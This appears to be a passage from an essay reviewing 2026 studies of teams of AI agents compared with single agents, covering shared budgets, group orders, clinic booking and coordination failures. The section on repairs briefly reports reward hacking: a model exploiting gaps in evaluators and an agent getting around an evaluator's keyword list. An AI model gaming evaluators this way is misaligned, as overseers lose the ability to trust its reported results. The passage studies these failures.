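The safety lead had authority to change any file. Only the combination of a lead and a specification closed the gap reliably across the models. Having the coders review one another's work didn't, and neither did telling each of them that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. That last result bears on whether a whole has the goals of its parts, because all eight coders had received the goal in writing and the team still didn't reliably pursue it. Giving one agent the job and the power to do it helped more.

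Diffusion of responsibility explains less of the gap between teams and single agents in the other programming task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Teams scored 3 to 17 points lower than single agents, but testing, discovery and fixing accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that share was not statistically significant. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, so a model's result on one task doesn't predict how a team of its copies will do on another.

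### Agents that serve different people

The sepsis team had a common assignment, but in *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each work for a different user and share a resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models. In each scenario, they compared the team of agents to a single agent, the coordinator, that serves all the users.

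In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a budget for running jobs overnight, but it is too small for all of them. The coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. Teams whose members could message one another achieved 30% and 12%, and teams without messaging achieved 7% and 2%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

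In another setting, agents placed a group order or booking, and one user had made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. This request was nearly always sent to the agent that completed the order. But that agent had received the message before acting in only 47 to 67% of cases, and when it hadn't, it was far less likely to honour the request.

Nobody gave the teams a common goal, and the total value was the researchers' own standard, so these results don't show that the teams had a bad goal. The agents had separate aims, like pedestrians on a street, and the group may have had none.

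*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that a group can do badly even when no member makes a mistake. Nine agents each choose between two services, A and B, without seeing one another's choices. A can complete six jobs and B two, but the agents know only that a recent job at A succeeded. Choosing A is sensible for each agent, but if all nine do, they complete six jobs and leave B unused, when splitting between the services could complete eight.

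Better reasoning could fix only part of this. The nine agents have identical prompts, so none of them can tell whether it should be one of the few that go to B. If they knew both capacities, each agent would choose A with a probability of 81% in the equilibrium the paper calculates, and the group would complete 7.29 jobs on average. Even the best shared probability, about 74%, would raise this only to about 7.4. The group can complete eight every time only if somebody gives the agents different instructions.

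### Where to make the repair

The way to fix the flaw in the transaction task is to add a check to the evaluator. Replacing the model would leave the gap open, and any search with enough runs might find it again. But if the model itself tends to exploit gaps, as R1-Zero seems to, closing one gap protects only that task, so the remedy is to change the model's training or use another model. The sepsis team needed someone responsible for the whole program rather than a different or retrained model, since the same model did much better alone.

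Some cases need more than one repair. The load-balancing evaluator leaked its data, and that needed fixing whatever the agent intended. But the agent got around the keyword list, which is also a reason to test how it behaves with other imperfect evaluators before trusting it with an unaudited task.

A successful repair doesn't prove where the fault was, either. In a third setting, agents had to find urgent appointments for patients at a fully booked clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent in the team to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. With Opus 5, the team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator, a single agent that had all the information. Splitting the work among agents can't have been the only problem if a few instructions took the team past the coordinator. The coordinator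 might also have improved with the same instructions.

Even when the organization is at fault, the right change depends on what went wrong. In the shared-budget setting, adding a team lead improved results at every team size. In the group orders, letting only a lead complete the order made almost no difference. With this change, Opus 5 honoured the request in 47.4% of previously failed attempts, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them without the change. When the software instead made the agent read its messages before completing the order, the figure rose to 73.1%.
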